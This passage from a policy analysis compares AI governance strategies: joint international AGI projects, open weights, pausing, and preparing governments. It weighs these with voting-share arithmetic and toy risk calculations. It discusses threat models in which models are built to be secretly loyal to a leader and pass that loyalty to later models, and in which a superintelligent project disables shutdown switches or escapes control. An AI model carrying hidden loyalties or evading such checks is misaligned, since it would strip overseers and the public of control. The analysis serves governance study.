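If p is 10%, the formula gives 10% for one project and 41% for five. It exaggerates the difference if all five use similar methods and would succeed or fail together. It also assumes that merging the projects doesn't change p. Hausenloy and colleagues concede that varied research groups would probably make faster progress on safety, and suggest that MAGIC could be a network of fewer than ten coordinated laboratories.

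### Whether a single project would slow down

Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, has published work on both sides of this question. Its paper *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) accepts that merging would reduce racing between Western developers, but finds the effect on the race with China unclear. Pooling Western compute could lengthen the American lead and so give the project more time to pause. But China might respond by merging its own laboratories or by trying to delay the American project, for example by blockading Taiwan. A government that had justified the merger as a way to beat China might also find it politically harder to stop at the critical moment.

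Some designs would speed AI up before slowing it down. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (January 2026) proposed training runs perhaps 3 or 10 times larger than would otherwise happen, to put the project decisively ahead. AGI would arrive sooner under this proposal, in exchange for giving the developers more control over when to stop and start. This applies the argument for a national lead to a coalition, and it has the same weakness, because nothing obliges the coalition to use its lead to improve safety.

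The effect on the theft of model weights is also uncertain. A single project would have fewer systems to defend and more money to defend them, but it would also be a more valuable target. Forethought thinks merging is more likely to keep the weights from minor thieves than from China, which would have the skill and a stronger motive to steal them. Governments could also require separate companies to meet the same security standards.

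### Who would belong, who would vote and who could leave

In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan for international control of atomic energy. Current proposals for AI range from a project run by one government to a company whose shares anyone can buy.

| Design | Members | Votes | Leaving | Outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| National "Manhattan Project" | One state | That state's government decides | No partners, so nothing to leave | No formal share or say |
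| MAGIC | Open to all states | Not specified | Not specified | No large training runs; no advanced chips |
| CERN-style laboratory | States that share the cost | One per state, as at CERN | Members can withdraw, as at CERN | Free to build their own |
| Intelsat-style consortium (2026 design) | Nine founding democracies, then others | By share of equity; US 52% | No procedure in the draft treaty | Benefits if they stop frontier training, otherwise no AI-related trade |
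| Open global investment | Anyone able to buy shares | By number and class of shares | Sell the shares | Regulate AI products at home |

In 2024, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, called for a Manhattan Project for AI. A national project is the simplest to set up because it needs no treaty, but it keeps only one country's options open, and perhaps only those of a few officials. Bostrom (2025), in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, points out that only a handful of congressional leaders knew about the original Manhattan Project. Harry Truman did not learn of it until he became president.

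CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, shows that states can jointly pay for equipment that would be hard for any one of them to justify. It has no power to stop others from building accelerators, though. A CERN for AI could share costs and safety research, but it would be one more competitor unless its members also agreed to ban rival projects.

The designs that do exclude competitors differ on China's role. Hausenloy and colleagues imagine the United States and China championing MAGIC together. In Forethought's 2026 design, the founders are the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. The design leaves China out because the United States would probably refuse to have it as a founder, but encourages it to join later. It also leaves out Taiwan, despite Taiwan's importance for chips, to make it easier for China to join.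 Countries that stay outside but stop training frontier models would receive some of the equity, limited access to the models and a promise that nobody would use AI to violate their sovereignty.

Bostrom's proposal relies on ordinary company law. One or more companies would develop AGI under government regulation and sell shares around the world, perhaps with a 20% limit for any single country. Governments would promise not to nationalise the companies, giving up that option so that investors could trust their property rights. The host government could still block a product or halt development.

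Bostrom argues that this would spread ownership more evenly than a national project. The Gini coefficient, the usual measure of inequality, is 0 when everyone has the same and close to 1 when one person has everything. Americans are 4.2% of the world's population, so if they shared a national project equally and nobody else owned any of it, the coefficient would be 1 − 0.042, or about 0.96. He estimates that the coefficient for the world's shareholdings is lower, at 0.90 to 0.92.

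This comparison covers ownership, but control could be much more concentrated. In Bostrom's illustration, some shares carry one vote and others carry 1,000. The 1,000-vote shares might go to key parties as founder shares, and if they made up 1% of all shares, they would carry 91% of the votes. Bostrom would like both profits and votes to be widely spread, but investors would have to read the company's charter to find out whether they were.

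### How Intelsat reduced American control

Intelsat is the best historical example of a founder agreeing in advance to lose control. The United States and its allies set it up in 1964 to own and run a worldwide system of communications satellites. As Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) explains, the United States was well ahead in the technology and could have built the system alone. It shared the project mainly to win influence in developing countries and a propaganda victory over the Soviet Union.

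Each member's votes depended on its expected use of the system, which gave the United States 60.1% at first. As new countries joined, the founders' shares shrank in proportion, but the newcomers together could never hold more than 17%. The agreement guaranteed that the American share would not fall below 50.5%. (Reducing 60.1% by 17% gives 49.9%, so either the guarantee went slightly beyond the dilution rule or the starting share was a little higher.)

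The United States could therefore win any ordinary vote alone, but it needed another 12.5% of the votes for fourteen kinds of important decision. Canada, Australia and Japan had only 8.5% between them, so at least one European country had to agree. The requirement fell to 8.5% after 60 days without agreement on budgets, contracts, launches or the satellites themselves. If Canada, Australia and Japan sided with the United States, the Europeans could therefore delay those decisions but not block them permanently.

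The founders also agreed to negotiate a permanent arrangement later. It took effect in 1973 and limited the United States to 40% of the votes, however much it used the system. To see what this changed, suppose a decision needs more than a share q of the votes. A member with a share w can then

- pass the decision alone if w > q
- block it alone if w ≥ 1 − q

With 50.5% of the vote and a simple majority rule, the United States could impose or block decisions alone. With 40% it could do neither without more than 10% from other members. If a decision required two-thirds, a member with 40% could still block it, because the others would have only 60%. A founder can therefore lose the power to impose decisions well before it loses the power to block them.

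COMSAT, the American company that managed the system, also handed over that role by 1979. The new agreement included a procedure for setting up separate satellite systems, which the first agreement had not allowed. Intelsat later faced competition from regional providers and fibre-optic cables, and its members privatised it in 2001.

The United States accepted these terms because it wanted a quick agreement and cared most about the early decisions, especially which type of satellite to use. Everyone also expected the American technological lead to shrink, which would strengthen the Europeans' position in the second negotiation. AGI might instead widen the American lead, and Forethought notes that the United States would be less willing to trade away later influence if it expected its dominance to grow. Its allies' best chance to bargain may come before AGI exists, while American developers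 still depend on Dutch chipmaking machines and Taiwanese chips.

Forethought's 2026 design borrows Intelsat's structure. The United States would have 52% of the equity and the votes that go with it, so it could win ordinary votes alone. The other eight founders would share 15%, and other countries and investors would hold the rest. Major decisions, such as what values to give the AI or when to release a model's weights, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders.

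The second condition may matter more than the first. Companies could buy equity but not vote, and some shares would remain unsold at the beginning. If only the founders were voting, the United States would have 52 of 67 votes, or 78%, enough to reach two-thirds alone. Under the second condition, it would still need five other founders to agree. But the draft treaty attached to the proposal includes only the two-thirds requirement. Unless its drafters restored the second condition or counted the unsold shares, the United States might control the major decisions too, including amendments to the treaty.

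### How one project could help a small group take power

A joint project can pause because it has no competitors, but that also means there may be nobody able to restrain it. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) argues that a few people, or even one, could seize control of an established democracy by using AI that surpasses the best human experts at tasks such as weapons design, strategy and hacking.

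Anthropic's worry about authoritarian states, that AI could free rulers from needing other people's cooperation, applies here too. Davidson and colleagues describe three ways in which this could happen in a democracy:

- Leaders could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that openly obey them alone.
- The head of an AI project could build systems that appear to serve the public but are secretly loyal to that person, and have them pass the same loyalty on to later models.
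- A few people could keep the most powerful capabilities to themselves and use them to plan, persuade or hack their way to power.

They think these dangers exist even with several developers but would each be harder to prevent with a single project. Only people with comparable expertise could check its models for secret loyalties, and nobody outside the project would have that expertise. The project might check the models with its own AI, which could have the same hidden loyalty. Without competitors, it would have less reason to sell its best models, so fewer outsiders would have similar ones. The army and the civil service would also depend on one supplier, so a single hidden flaw could affect both.

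The size of this danger depends on how far ahead the project gets. Tom Davidson estimates a 40% chance that, once AI can do all AI research, better software alone would produce three years' worth of progress in four months. In that case, even a short lead could mean a large difference in power. If progress is much slower, rival governments and outside experts have more time to notice what is happening and react.

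Davidson and colleagues would avoid centralising AI development unless it is necessary to reduce other risks. Forethought's 2024 analysis similarly concludes that a single Western project is "probably net bad", but stresses how uncertain this is. It argues that regulation could prevent much of the harm from competition between Western companies, and it puts the risk from misaligned AI below 10%, lower than many other estimates.

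Someone who thinks loss of control is more likely could accept the whole argument about coups and still want one project. Suppose, with invented numbers, that merging the projects reduces the chance of losing control by a third but raises the chance of a coup from 3% to 8%. If the chance of losing control starts at 10%, merging lowers it by about 3 percentage points, which is less than the 5 points it adds to the chance of a coup. If it starts at 40%, merging lowers it by about 13 points, which outweighs the same 5-point increase. This comparison treats the two outcomes as equally bad and assumes that merging would make the AI safer, which is unclear if China responds by speeding up.

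Forethought's 2026 proposal tentatively favours an international project over one run by the US government alone, partly because one leader would find it harder to dominate several governments. This is consistent with the 2024 analysis, which compared one Western project with several, because an international project could be safer than a national one but still more dangerous than well-regulated private competition.

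### Whether the safeguards would outlast success

Supporters of a joint project have proposed safeguards against these dangers. Most would work reasonably well while the project still depended on its members, but a project that had already succeeded would be harder to restrain. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) argues that if AGI quickly led to superintelligence, the first project to build it could become, in effect, a world government. It might automate nearly the whole economy, build an army and stop anyone else from developing a rival system. The project could choose to give power back, but nobody could force it to. Forethought presents this as a possibility worth taking seriously, and also describes futures in which competitors soon catch up.

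#### Divided control

In the 2026 design, half of the project's computing power would be outside the United States, and the leaders of all founding countries would have access to switches that could shut down the data centres. The project would encrypt the model weights and give each founder a part. Six of the nine founders would have to agree to decrypt the weights, so the United States could not take the model alone, and any four founders could prevent decryption. Forethought adds that this arrangement depends on whether such encryption is technically feasible.

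These measures give the smaller members real power at first. They would probably be weaker once the model was running, because a computer normally has to decrypt weights to use them, and someone who controlled the building might then copy them. The switches would protect the other members only while the project needed the data centres they could shut down. A government with a working superintelligence and enough chips at home might be able to replace those data centres, or ask the AI to disable the switches.

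The number of founders who must agree to use a switch also matters. If any one founder could shut down everything, each could threaten to do so to win concessions. If all nine had to agree, the United States could block a shutdown aimed at itself. Bostrom mentions an intermediate arrangement in which a set number of key holders could disable the hardware together. This avoids both problems, though the members would have to notice that something was wrong before the switches stopped working.

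Divided control doesn't protect outsiders if the members act together. If a coalition included the main chip suppliers, other countries would have less leverage over it than over the United States alone. Forethought warns that excluded countries might steal the weights, cut corners on safety or attack the project. It therefore recommends giving them large benefits and credible promises to respect their sovereignty. Such promises are easiest to believe while others can still punish the project for breaking them.

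#### Published rules for the AI

Davidson and colleagues want developers to write rules for how their models should behave and publish as much of them as security allows. The rules would require AI to obey the law and refuse to help anyone seize power or hide loyalties in other models. The 2026 design would similarly forbid loyalty to any one person or country.

This safeguard could become stronger as AI takes over more work. A leader who relied on millions of AI systems would need their help to seize power, and systems that reliably refused would obstruct the leader as disobedient soldiers and officials do now. However, the leader might retrain the models or use a version without the restrictions. Davidson and colleagues would therefore divide the development process between teams, have several people review the code, and keep a digital fingerprint of each model to reveal tampering. They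 want these measures to bind even the most senior executives.

Publishing a rule doesn't show that the model follows it, and a single project leaves few outsiders qualified to check. Somebody also has to interpret unclear rules. If the AI follows what the people who wrote the rules privately meant, those people have too much power. If it always defers to a committee, the committee could stage a coup. Davidson and colleagues identify this problem but do not fully solve it.

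#### An end date

The 2026 draft treaty is an interim agreement. Its members would negotiate a permanent one within five years of developing AGI or by 2045, whichever came first. This would avoid deciding permanently how to govern a very different world before anyone understood it, and the negotiators could use advanced AI to help design a better system.

The Intelsat example supports having such a date, since the United States gave up its majority. But America's partners were becoming better able to build their own satellites, and American power did not depend on keeping the organisation. Five years after AGI, the American government might no longer need its partners. An expiry date would then help only if it triggered something automatically, such as the project losing access to its data centres, and if the members could still enforce that. A date set before AGI would be easier to enforce,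 but might end the arrangement just before the members needed it.

#### Keeping capability outside the project

A different approach is to limit what the joint project does. Forethought suggests it could carry out only the first stage of training and safety testing, then share models close to the frontier with private companies, which would adapt them and compete to sell them. Davidson and colleagues also propose giving auditors, several branches of government and allied countries access to capabilities too dangerous for the public.

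Outsiders with capable models of their own could check the project's work and would be harder to overpower, which is also part of the case for open weights. This safeguard is therefore more likely to last than a written rule alone, but it still depends on the project continuing to share. Forethought observes that competing companies have to offer good products to survive, whereas a single project would do so only by policy, which it could later change. Sharing more also reduces the benefit of merging, because companies with nearly equal models could more easily become competitors again.

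Davidson and colleagues admit that a powerful leader could remove many of the safeguards they propose. They still think the safeguards would greatly reduce the risk of a leader seizing power, because removing some of them requires several parties' consent, and because a leader may never consider seizing power unless an easy opportunity appears. This is a good argument for putting safeguards in place early, but it is weaker for a project that gains an overwhelming advantage within months, because the project may no longer need other parties' consent by the time they realise they should withhold it.

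### What governments and companies had done by late 2026

Bostrom wrote in 2025 that no international organisation was running a frontier AGI project and no national government was publicly known to be running one. This appears to have still been true in late 2026.

That year's cooperation was more limited than a joint project. Amodei's pacing plan would leave companies competing with each other, and the hotline between the United States and China does not involve building anything together. The World AI Cooperation Organization, which China proposed in 2025, is meant to help governments cooperate on AI governance and widen access to AI, and countries could join it without giving up any models or chips. A joint project would require its members to combine their researchers, computing power and model weights and, in most designs, to stop frontier development outside the project.

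A full merger would raise a greater antitrust problem than agreements to slow down, because it would end all competition between American companies. Bostrom's single-company version assumes the US government would agree not to enforce antitrust law.

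## The case for preparing governments to act later

A pause, a protected lead, tested open models and a joint project all depend on governments that understand frontier AI and can act on what they know. Winter and Bullock, of the Institute for Law & AI, think democratic governments should acquire that ability before they choose among such strategies, and avoid heavy regulation in the meantime. They call this approach radical optionality, and it rests on four assumptions:

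- There is a real possibility that transformative AI, which would change society at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did, will arrive within ten years.
- Nobody knows what such systems will be able to do, what benefits and risks they will bring, or how society should best manage them.
- A technology this powerful, with both civilian and military uses, will need some government oversight.
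- Building institutions that can provide the oversight takes years, so governments can't wait until the systems exist.

An earlier draft by Winter and Bullock included a fifth assumption, that the benefits of transformative AI will probably outweigh its risks. They dropped it from the final list, but half of their programme still depends on something like it. Someone who expects AI to do more harm than good can agree that governments should prepare, but has little reason to agree that they should hold off on strict rules in the meantime. Winter and Bullock justify holding off with a rule of thumb, that new technologies have usually benefited society in the long run.

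### What governments would build now

Each measure in the programme is meant to make a later choice possible or easier.

| What governments would do now | What they could do later |
|---|---|
| Make developers publish safety policies and report sensitive details confidentially | Write rules for a specific danger, or decide that none are needed |
| Protect employees who report serious risks | Intervene over a danger the developer has not disclosed |
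| Share information between agencies and with allies | Coordinate an emergency response at short notice |
| Test models before release and support independent testers | Delay or change a model while only its developer has it |
| Set security standards for model weights and secret algorithms | Control how a model is used, because no foreign state has a copy |
| Let agencies update legal definitions | Apply a law to models that legislators did not foresee |
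| Hire more technical experts than current rules require | Draft and enforce demanding rules quickly |
| Keep state laws until a federal replacement exists | Choose a national rule after seeing how the state rules work |

Winter and Bullock expect these measures to burden developers very little. The Biden administration proposed a reporting rule that would have required about five companies to each send the government one email every few months. The companies suggested changes but did not object to the basic idea. Whistleblower protection matters partly because a developer can endanger the public without breaking any law, and California's AI safety law protects only certain employees who report catastrophic risks.

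The case for flexible definitions draws on SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024. It would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. Within months of the veto, the Chinese company DeepSeek had apparently spent less than $6 million on the final training run of the base model behind its R1 system. Legislators would have had to pass a new bill to change the threshold, while an agency could have changed it much faster.

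Winter and Bullock also argue that deregulation can be hard to reverse. In 2025, the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed ten-year ban on state AI regulation from a larger bill. Congress passed only 27 laws in 2023, so Winter and Bullock think it probably would not have repealed such a ban or filled the gap with federal rules. Howard has the same worry about regulation, that legislators might be unable to undo early rules on AI development.

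The approach is radical mainly in how much money and political effort governments should be willing to put into it. Winter and Bullock would have governments use both freely, arguing that a measure with a 95% chance of being wasted is still worthwhile if it has a 5% chance of improving a transition this important. That seems right for money, provided that a failed measure does no harm. It is less convincing for political effort, because a legislature that works on one AI bill for a year may not take up another.

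### Why not leave AI to the market, or regulate it first

Libertarian writers such as Adam Thierer want governments to enforce existing laws and otherwise let companies innovate without permission. Winter and Bullock have some sympathy for this view, since they think overregulating nuclear power probably caused hundreds of thousands of deaths from air pollution, and that the US government was right to leave the early internet mostly alone. But almost nobody thinks private citizens should be free to buy nuclear weapons. If AI becomes similarly important to the military, governments will regulate it, and an unprepared government will probably do so badly. Bullock (2026) adds that companies may prefer a competent regulator if the public suddenly demands action.

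At the other extreme, a strict precautionary rule would ban AI development until developers had proved it safe. Winter and Bullock object that this ignores the harm regulation can do. They are also sceptical of writing detailed rules in advance, citing a 1992 American law on home audio recording that personal computers soon made mostly obsolete. In the podcast *Scaling Laws, Radical Optionality*, Rozenshtein, Winter and Bullock (2026) also discussed the risk that Europe's precautionary approach produces rules that regulators lack the expertise to enforce.

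These examples are good evidence that governments predict technology poorly, but weaker evidence for waiting, because society could later correct a bad law on home taping or an under-regulated internet. Advocates of a pause think nobody would be able to correct a loss of control over superintelligence.

### When to use the option

The power to regulate does little if nobody decides to use it. Winter and Bullock propose that governments act once it is clear that AI poses an intolerable risk. They suggest rules that take effect after a specified event, but do not say which events should count. The case of Credit Suisse shows why this matters. In *Who Can Say No?*, Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026) describe how the Swiss financial regulator had broad powers over the bank and had expressed concerns about it for years. The regulator never used its strongest power, and the bank collapsed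 in 2023.

It is hard to agree on a trigger because people disagree about the cost of a mistaken halt. Suppose a halt costs C and would prevent a catastrophe that would cost L. If the catastrophe would otherwise happen with probability p, the halt is worthwhile when

p > C / L

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the catastrophe would do 100 units of harm. Someone who thinks a three-month halt would do 3 units of harm should order it once the probability of catastrophe is above 3%. Someone who thinks the halt would also give a rival the lead, and so do 30 units of harm, should wait until the probability is above 30%. The two could agree about the evidence and still disagree about whether to order the halt.

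In November 2026, California Governor Gavin Newsom's administration proposed a power to halt AI models immediately. Officials could use it if they had compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk of losing human control, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*. If "compelling" means more likely than not, this is stricter than either threshold in the example. A practical reason for being strict is that halts ordered at a probability of 3% would be unnecessary 97 times in 100, and few governments could keep using such a power for long. But officials who wait for compelling evidence will let through many risks that they would stop if they followed the simple calculation.

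Rosenbacke and colleagues propose that each developer publish in advance the checks it must complete before its next major step, much as stock exchanges decide beforehand how far prices can fall before trading stops. They accept that somebody must still define the conditions and judge whether the developer has met them. Settling these matters early helps because nobody yet knows which company's product the rule will stop.

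### Whether governments have enough time

In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) argues that governments could lose all ability to restrain AI if advanced hardware spreads widely, algorithms keep improving, or a developer releases a catastrophically dangerous model. He thinks nobody may be able to tell when the point of no return is near, so he recommends acting early, while the measures are still fairly cheap.

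This supports Winter and Bullock's view that governments should start preparing now, but it makes their restraint in the meantime riskier. If dangerous systems are two years away, a government that starts today may still be too late, however much it spends. Winter and Bullock suggest a reserve corps of private-sector experts whom the US government could call on in an emergency, which would save some of the time needed to recruit permanent staff.

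An emergency could leave much less time than that. According to Rosenbacke and colleagues, OpenAI's engineers noticed unauthorised traffic from its agents in May, before the Hugging Face breach, but nobody understood its wider significance until an audit in July. Al Bayan's *كاليفورنيا تتحرك لانتزاع زر إيقاف الذكاء الاصطناعي من الشركات* reports that California's proposal would shorten the deadline for reporting serious incidents from 15 days to 48 hours, or 24 hours if a catastrophe is imminent. A shorter deadline helps only after somebody has recognised the incident, which took about two months at OpenAI. The delay is a better argument for hiring experts who can recognise warning signs than for stricter deadlines.

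### Whether governments would abuse their powers

Winter and Bullock leave broader emergency powers out of their programme because of the danger of abuse. They think the US Department of War misused such powers to punish Anthropic for its position in a contract negotiation. Yet they concede that in a real emergency a government might need to take the same steps, such as excluding a company from military supply chains or forcing it to change a model. They prefer measures like testing, which help officials protect citizens without making citizens much easier to threaten. They also suggest that officials use only AI systems that refuse illegal orders.

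Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark supports all their recommendations, but in *Import AI 456* he doubts that mild powers always stay mild, because a determined government can stretch them well beyond what their drafters intended.

The events of 2026 support Clark's doubt. On 2 June, President Trump signed an order asking developers to give the government up to 30 days to assess frontier models before release. The review was voluntary and gave the government no authority to block a release, according to Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026). Ten days later, the government issued the export-control order that led Anthropic to switch off two models worldwide. *The Law of Stop* (2026) notes that the government has neither published the order nor stated its legal basis. In October, Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) described a "de facto"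 AI licensing system whose rules the administration had not published either. The libertarian Cato Institute's *We're Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?* warns that the executive can impose heavy sanctions on AI companies without a specific law or published reasons.

Declining to create emergency powers therefore offers little protection, because a government can use its general powers instead. A specific law could at least define the trigger, provide for court review and set an end date. The Cato Institute paper *The Emergency Need to Limit Emergency Powers* argues for setting such limits before a crisis. During the COVID-19 pandemic, Pennsylvania's voters limited emergency declarations to 21 days unless the legislature extended them, but only after the governor had used the power. California's AI proposal would let developers challenge a halt in court and require officials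 to lift it once the imminent danger had passed. A specific law would prevent abuse only if it replaced or restricted the general powers, because officials could otherwise choose whichever power had the fewest limits.

### Who could halt a frontier developer

Rosenbacke and colleagues argue that an AI system is under control only if identifiable people can detect a serious problem and stop the system in time, and must answer for failing to do so. The table applies this test to the people and governments that might intervene. The federal proposal, described in Law360's *Proposed AI Bill Lets DHS Hit 'Kill Switch' On Risky Systems*, is a bipartisan bill that would let the Department of Homeland Security shut down systems capable of catastrophic harm.

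| Who | What they could do in late 2026 | Proposed change |
|---|---|---|
| The developer's executives | Stop their own training runs and releases | Publish who decides and on what conditions |
| Outside evaluators | Ask questions, warn or publish | A contract letting them stop specified actions |
| US federal government | Use general powers such as export controls | Shutdown orders from Homeland Security |
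| California | No emergency power to halt a model | Halt orders, with court review |

Rosenbacke and colleagues agree with Karpf that Amodei's embedded evaluators would be weaker than bank supervisors, who can move from questions to warnings to binding orders. They propose a gradual route to similar authority.

A company would begin by publishing who can stop a training run, a release or a running AI agent, and how long each new model took to build and to check. One company could do this alone, without having to slow down or reveal what its models can do. It would face administrative costs and more scrutiny, and after an accident it could no longer claim that nobody had known about a problem. But if customers and investors did not reward its openness, it would pay for better governance and gain nothing.

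The next step is a contract giving an independent supervisor power to stop the company. Signing would hurt the company much more if its rivals had not signed one too, so Rosenbacke and colleagues would bring the contract into force only after a set number of companies had agreed. They would eventually want legislation, because a company could withdraw from a contract just when the stakes were highest.

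The first step is easy to take largely because it gives nobody new power to stop anything. A company could publish everything the paper recommends and still let its chief executive overrule every warning, although outsiders would know who was responsible. Three of the paper's four authors disclose that they work on tools for this kind of decision review, so they have an interest in companies adopting it.

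### What supporters of a pause or a lead would add

Supporters of a pause can accept most of this programme. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) argues for a global halt but acknowledges that the political will for one is still insufficient. It also uses the word "optionality" for MIRI's off switch. Supporters of the off switch could work with Winter and Bullock on testing, reporting and expert staff.

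Supporters of a pause would still consider the programme inadequate, because an off switch must be able to sustain a worldwide halt for a long time. Winter and Bullock's list does not include tracking chips, international inspections or limits on publishing dangerous models. Even an excellent American agency might conclude in 2029 that development had to stop, then find that too many people already had the chips and models to continue. They also object to letting companies build more dangerous systems while governments prepare.

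Those who want to keep a lead have different reasons to support this preparation. Better security would make it harder for China to steal American models, and Winter and Bullock argue that even Aschenbrenner's government-run project would go better with experienced officials. The measures also seem too small a burden to affect the lead much, judging by Alexander's estimate for a somewhat different set of safety rules.

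But the programme would do little to widen the lead, since it would not tighten chip controls or restrict distillation. Its security standards would be voluntary, though the government could require companies to meet them to win federal contracts. Aschenbrenner would probably consider this too weak against a determined foreign intelligence service.

The powers that governments might later use would also apply mainly to companies in their jurisdiction. An American official with good evidence that a model was dangerous could halt its developer, but better information about American models would not help the official predict what Chinese developers would do during the halt.

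## How the baseline and the threat model change the answer

All five strategies would keep options open if their supporters were right about what will happen otherwise. A person's baseline is what they assume will happen if nobody follows their strategy, and their threat model is their account of which danger matters most, who causes it and how. People who expect China to take the lead as soon as the United States slows down see a pause as giving up a choice, while people who expect developers to race until they build a system nobody can control see it as the only way to keep one.

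| Strategy | Baseline | Most feared threat | Whose options it counts | Step it treats as irreversible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow or pause | Developers race towards systems nobody understands | Loss of control | Humanity's | Building a system nobody can correct |
| Keep a lead | Rivals advance at full speed and exploit any delay | Domination by an authoritarian state | Those of the United States and its allies | Letting a rival gain a decisive advantage |
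| Release weights | A few companies or governments control the best models | Concentrated power | Those of users, small companies and smaller states | Letting a few organisations gain power nobody can take back |
| Build one joint project | Competing developers cannot afford to stop | Loss of control caused by competition | The members' | A reckless step by a developer afraid of losing |
| Prepare governments | Powerful AI arrives before governments understand it | A late or incompetent response | Those of democratic governments | Missing the time to prepare, or fixing rigid rules too early |

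Many people hold views from several rows. Amodei fears both loss of control and Chinese domination. Kumari reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, names loss of control and the concentration of power in one person or company as the two major risks. Others say which danger they consider greater. When US Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the armed forces to put AI into a variety of systems, he said that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", according to Homeland Security News Wire's *The AI Race Isn’t Real*. The Cato Institute's *Open Source AI May Be a Solution, Not a Threat* argues that the greater risk with open models at present is that government restrictions would harm innovation and liberty.

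People also disagree about baselines because they have different policies in mind. Winter and Bullock doubt that restricting innovation in democracies would make a catastrophe less likely in the long run, since research would almost certainly continue in authoritarian states. That is a reasonable objection to an American ban, but MIRI's draft treaty would include China, so its drafters could accept the objection and still want the treaty. They would have to show that China would sign and comply.

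### When slowing down pays

Suppose a leading state must choose between racing and slowing down. It worries about two disasters: somebody losing control of AI, and a rival using AI to dominate that state.

| Course of action | Loss of control | Domination by a rival | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race | 20% | 10% | 30% |
| Slow down, and the rival follows | 10% | 10% | 20% |
| Slow down, and the rival does not follow | 18% | 20% | 38% |

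If both sides slow down, they have more time for safety work and the gap between them stays the same. If only the leader slows down, the risk of losing control hardly falls, because the rival may build a system that escapes human control. The rival may also overtake the leader, so the risk of domination doubles.

Slowing therefore lowers the total risk by 10 percentage points if the rival follows and raises it by 8 if the rival doesn't. If q is the probability that the rival follows, slowing is better on average when

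10q > 8(1 − q)

Slowing down is therefore the better choice only if q is above 8/18, or about 44%. Someone who puts q at 60% should slow down and someone who puts it at 30% should race, even if they agree about everything else in the table.

Adding the two columns assumes that both disasters are equally bad. If domination by a rival is w times as bad as losing control, the threshold becomes

q > (10w − 2) / (10w + 8)

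| Domination by a rival, compared with loss of control | Slowing pays if the rival follows with a probability above |
|---|---|
| Half as bad | 23% |
| Equally bad | 44% |
| Twice as bad | 64% |

If domination is less than a fifth as bad, slowing is better whatever the rival does. MIRI regards human extinction as the likely default outcome, so it would presumably choose a low w. Transformer reports that the investor Marc Andreessen called Chinese global dominance "the single greatest risk of AI", so he would choose a high w. The two could agree on the probabilities and still recommend opposite policies.

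A state can also seek a more limited agreement. According to Kumari, Amodei thinks an agreement with authoritarian governments would need either strong verification or terms so limited that cheating would not bring an existential military advantage. Suppose a limited agreement lowers the total risk by 4 points if the rival keeps it and raises it by 2 if the rival cheats. It is then better than racing when q is above 33% and better than the full slowdown when q is below 50%. A state that is moderately doubtful about its rival should therefore prefer the limited agreement, while a more trusting one should try for the full slowdown.

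### Adding open weights to the example

Suppose there is also a 10% chance that a small group, such as a company's leaders or a few officials, seizes power using AI that nobody else has. Suppose too that publishing the weights of a leading model would cut this chance to 4%. Publishing them then reduces the total risk only if it raises the risk of misuse by less than 6 percentage points.

That limit depends on how much open weights reduce the risk of captured power. Someone who thinks power comes mostly from compute might expect release to lower that risk only from 10% to 9%, in which case one percentage point of added misuse risk would cancel the benefit. Release could also affect the race. If rivals learned enough from the model to raise the risk of domination by 2 points, the limit on added misuse risk would fall from the original 6 points to 4.

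Supporters of open release often add that somebody else will publish anyway. *To beat China, embrace open-source AI*, a Mint article by writers from Andreessen Horowitz, argues that threats of regulation discouraged American developers from publishing and that Chinese models filled the gap. If so, withholding an American model does little to prevent misuse and little to weaken protection against captured power, because people can use a Chinese model instead.

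If an equivalent Chinese model has an 80% chance of appearing at the same time anyway, a release that would otherwise have cut the risk of captured power by 6 points and added 8 points of misuse risk now cuts the first by 1.2 and adds 1.6 to the second. The release still adds more risk than it removes, but the net increase falls from 2 points to 0.4. The answer changes only if the American release has some benefit that the Chinese one lacks. For the writers from Andreessen Horowitz it does, because they also care about American competitiveness.

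### Comparing one plan at its best with another at its worst

Both sides can truthfully compare racing's 30% risk with a figure for slowing that favours them, either 20% or 38%, by picking the row about the rival's response that suits them. Vice President JD Vance did something similar when he warned, as quoted by Homeland Security News Wire, that a pause for safety could leave Americans "enslaved" to Chinese-controlled AI. This might happen, but it is the worst version of the bottom row, and a fair comparison would also include the chance that China slows down too.

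Supporters of slowing can make the same mistake by comparing a well-run slowdown with a careless race. In November, Amodei objected to the idea that building AI is like rolling dice with a fixed chance of disaster, because that chance depends on how developers build it. Suppose better safeguards reduced the risk of losing control during a race to 12%, and slowing brought no further improvement. Racing would then carry a total risk of 22%, and slowing would be the better choice only if the rival followed with a probability above 89%. Anyone relying on this argument would have to show that companies would take such care while racing.

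Assumptions about the rival also have to be the same in every row. *America First*, a newsletter essay about pacing, points to a tension between the common claims that China would overtake the United States if the United States slowed down and that Chinese models improve by copying American ones. If Chinese developers depend on copying, they would have less to copy when American developers slow down.

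In an earlier interview with ChinaTalk, Amodei called it "absolutely correct" that China would jump ahead if America slowed itself down. The newer ChinaTalk analysis is more optimistic. It compares Chinese laboratories to a cyclist who rides close behind the leader and so faces less wind. They can distil American models, adopt methods that American laboratories have already proved, and buy specialised training data months later at a much lower price. The analysis estimates that China's lag would roughly double without these advantages.

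Suppose the rival is so dependent that slowing unilaterally raises the risk of domination only from 10% to 13%. The total risk in the bottom row is then 31%, and slowing is the better choice if the probability that the rival follows is above 9%. *America First* describes its argument as speculation, and notes that Chinese laboratories have pioneered techniques that American ones now use. Still, anyone who cites copying as a reason for tighter controls on China should also account for it when estimating how much a slowdown would raise the risk of domination.

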